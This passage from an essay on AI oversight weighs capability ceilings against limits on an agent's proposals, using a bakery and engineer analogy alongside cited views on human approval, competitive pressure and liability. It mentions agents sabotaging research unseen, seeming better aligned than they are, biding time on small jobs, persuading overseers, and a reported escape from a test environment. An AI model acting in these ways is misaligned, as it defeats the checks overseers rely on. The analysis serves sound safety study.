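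Both remedies are meant to get work out of an agent that knows its aims differ from its overseer's. Some people object that an AI clever enough for this research would notice the difference and refuse to help, but noticing it doesn't imply refusing. The bakery's owner gets her new baking schedule even though the engineer knows he wants to sell parts. But an agent that resents the limits has a reason to do the research badly in ways its overseer can't see.

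Some evidence suggests that AI can do useful work of this kind. For example, AI agents at Anthropic improved weak-to-strong training, though they relied on a score that most overseers wouldn't have. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) takes a position between the two camps. It predicts that AI will play a growing part in safety research and supports this use, but it rejects the plan of building an expert AI researcher and leaving it to solve alignment before anyone deploys more general systems.

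The two sides disagree mostly about whether many small, checkable improvements can add up quickly enough to prevent the catastrophe Yudkowsky fears, and nobody has measured that.

### The pressure to remove limits

Even a limit worth keeping may not survive daily use. In a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman proposed building AI systems that ask a person before doing anything consequential, such as spending a large sum or firing someone. Pressing "OK" wouldn't be enough. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, so the AI might have to teach her the background and then give her a quiz. (A quiz can show that she followed the explanation, but not that she could foresee what the explanation left out.)

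Schulman thought the requirement could already help against scams, for instance when an AI assistant is about to give someone's login details to another site. He also called the idea deeply flawed. He expected strong pressure to drop it because it would slow things down, but he was more worried that regulators would apply it too widely. Unnecessary limits can last for decades when people's jobs depend on them. New York's subway trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for them, he said, and workers in every occupation might press for similar rules against AI.

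The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a smaller case in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He was testing Claude Code, a program that writes software by running commands on the user's computer. It asked his permission before taking potentially harmful actions. He often didn't understand the proposed action or its purpose, and he soon got tired of being asked. Although no competitor was forcing him to, he gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

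Blanket permission was less risky because the program could only reach files in the folder where it was working. Lee thinks organizations can still oversee agents by giving each copy access to only what its task requires, letting it work without interruption, and reviewing the result before using it. A person then makes one larger approval instead of many small ones, with a complete result to judge.

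Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned in 2024 that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on human checking or lose to rivals that did. Lee replies that banks and hospitals could already work faster with fewer reviews but choose not to, because a serious mistake would do them too much harm. He also points out that carrying out a plan usually takes much longer than reviewing it. An AI might design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months.

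The time a company saves by dropping review depends on how long review takes compared with the work itself. If a factory takes 50 weeks to build and two to review, skipping the review saves 4% of the time. If an AI writes a piece of software in five minutes and a person needs 40 to review it, skipping the review makes the work nine times faster. Lee's argument is persuasive for factories but much less so for software, where the company that doubled its developers' output also let human review decline.

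One of Lee's readers objected that a closed environment works only if the agent can't break out, and human approval only if the agent can't talk people into approving. OpenAI's agents did break out of a closed test environment in July 2026. Lee said he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and his argument is much weaker for anyone who does.

A company will also accept too much risk if other people bear most of the damage. In the earlier comparison with a possible loss of 1,000, the unrestricted agent was worth using only if *p* was below 7.3%. If the company pays just 100 of that loss and the public pays the rest, the company does best with the unrestricted agent whenever *p* is below 35.7%. Korinek and Balwit would call this a failure of *social alignment*, because the system serves its operator but not everyone it affects. They think fixing such failures generally takes outside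 intervention, such as laws or social norms. Making the company liable for the full loss would bring its threshold back to 7.3% if it could pay.

Developers can keep using limits that have some drawbacks. Carlsmith argues that the burden of safety measures only needs to be low enough to prevent disaster under the competition developers actually face, and that most developers have their own reasons to avoid losing control. A faster review tool may therefore improve safety as much as a stricter rule would, if it keeps people from switching off the rule they already have.

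### Which limit to relax first

An overseer who starts with both remedies can relax them one at a time, and the better one to relax first depends on which proposals are available. With all six of the engineer's original proposals, the bakery owner gains by removing the ceiling first and loses by removing the restriction first. Without the pump and the baking schedule, removing the ceiling first gains her nothing, while removing the restriction first helps a little.

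If the proposals include a good idea that is hard to find but easy to understand, she should raise the ceiling first. If the good ideas are simple enough for a weaker engineer but too technical for her, and he has no easy way to cheat, she should relax the restriction first. She doesn't know in advance which case she is in, so she has to consider what evidence each order would give her.

Starting with a weak agent makes sense if the overseer doesn't yet trust her own rules. The agent will probably exploit some of the gaps in them, but the damage should be small enough for her to close those gaps. She learns little, though, about how the rules would hold up against a stronger agent. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky warns that some problems may appear only at high levels of intelligence, including an AI's ability to seem better aligned than it is, and that others may come back after a first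 fix. Whenever she raises the limit on capability, she should therefore treat the agent as a new one and tighten the restriction on its proposals again until it has built up its own record.

The overseer can safely start with a strong agent if her check works equally well at any level of capability. If all she wants is a formal proof of a theorem she has chosen, a ceiling on capability would mostly reduce the number of proofs she gets. The same goes if the agent can only choose from a short list of settings that she knows to be harmless and has no other way to affect her. Few tasks allow a check like that. Carlsmith notes that throttling can't be the whole answer for a superintelligence, since an AI held below that level isn't a superintelligence. He expects that blocking all of a superintelligence's schemes by controlling its surroundings would require superhuman help, and he considers it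 very risky to get that help from AI systems that nobody can trust.

Relaxing a restriction gradually, while the agent's capability stays the same, gives more useful evidence, because the record comes from the agent the owner will go on using. She might let the engineer do jobs she can't follow if they cost less than £200 and she can undo them, then raise the limit to £400 after a year without trouble. The limit has to cover the damage a job could do as well as its price, since the settings that rotted the roof cost almost nothing. She shouldn't remove the limit altogether because of his good record, since an engineer waiting for a chance to make £10,000 will behave perfectly on the small jobs.
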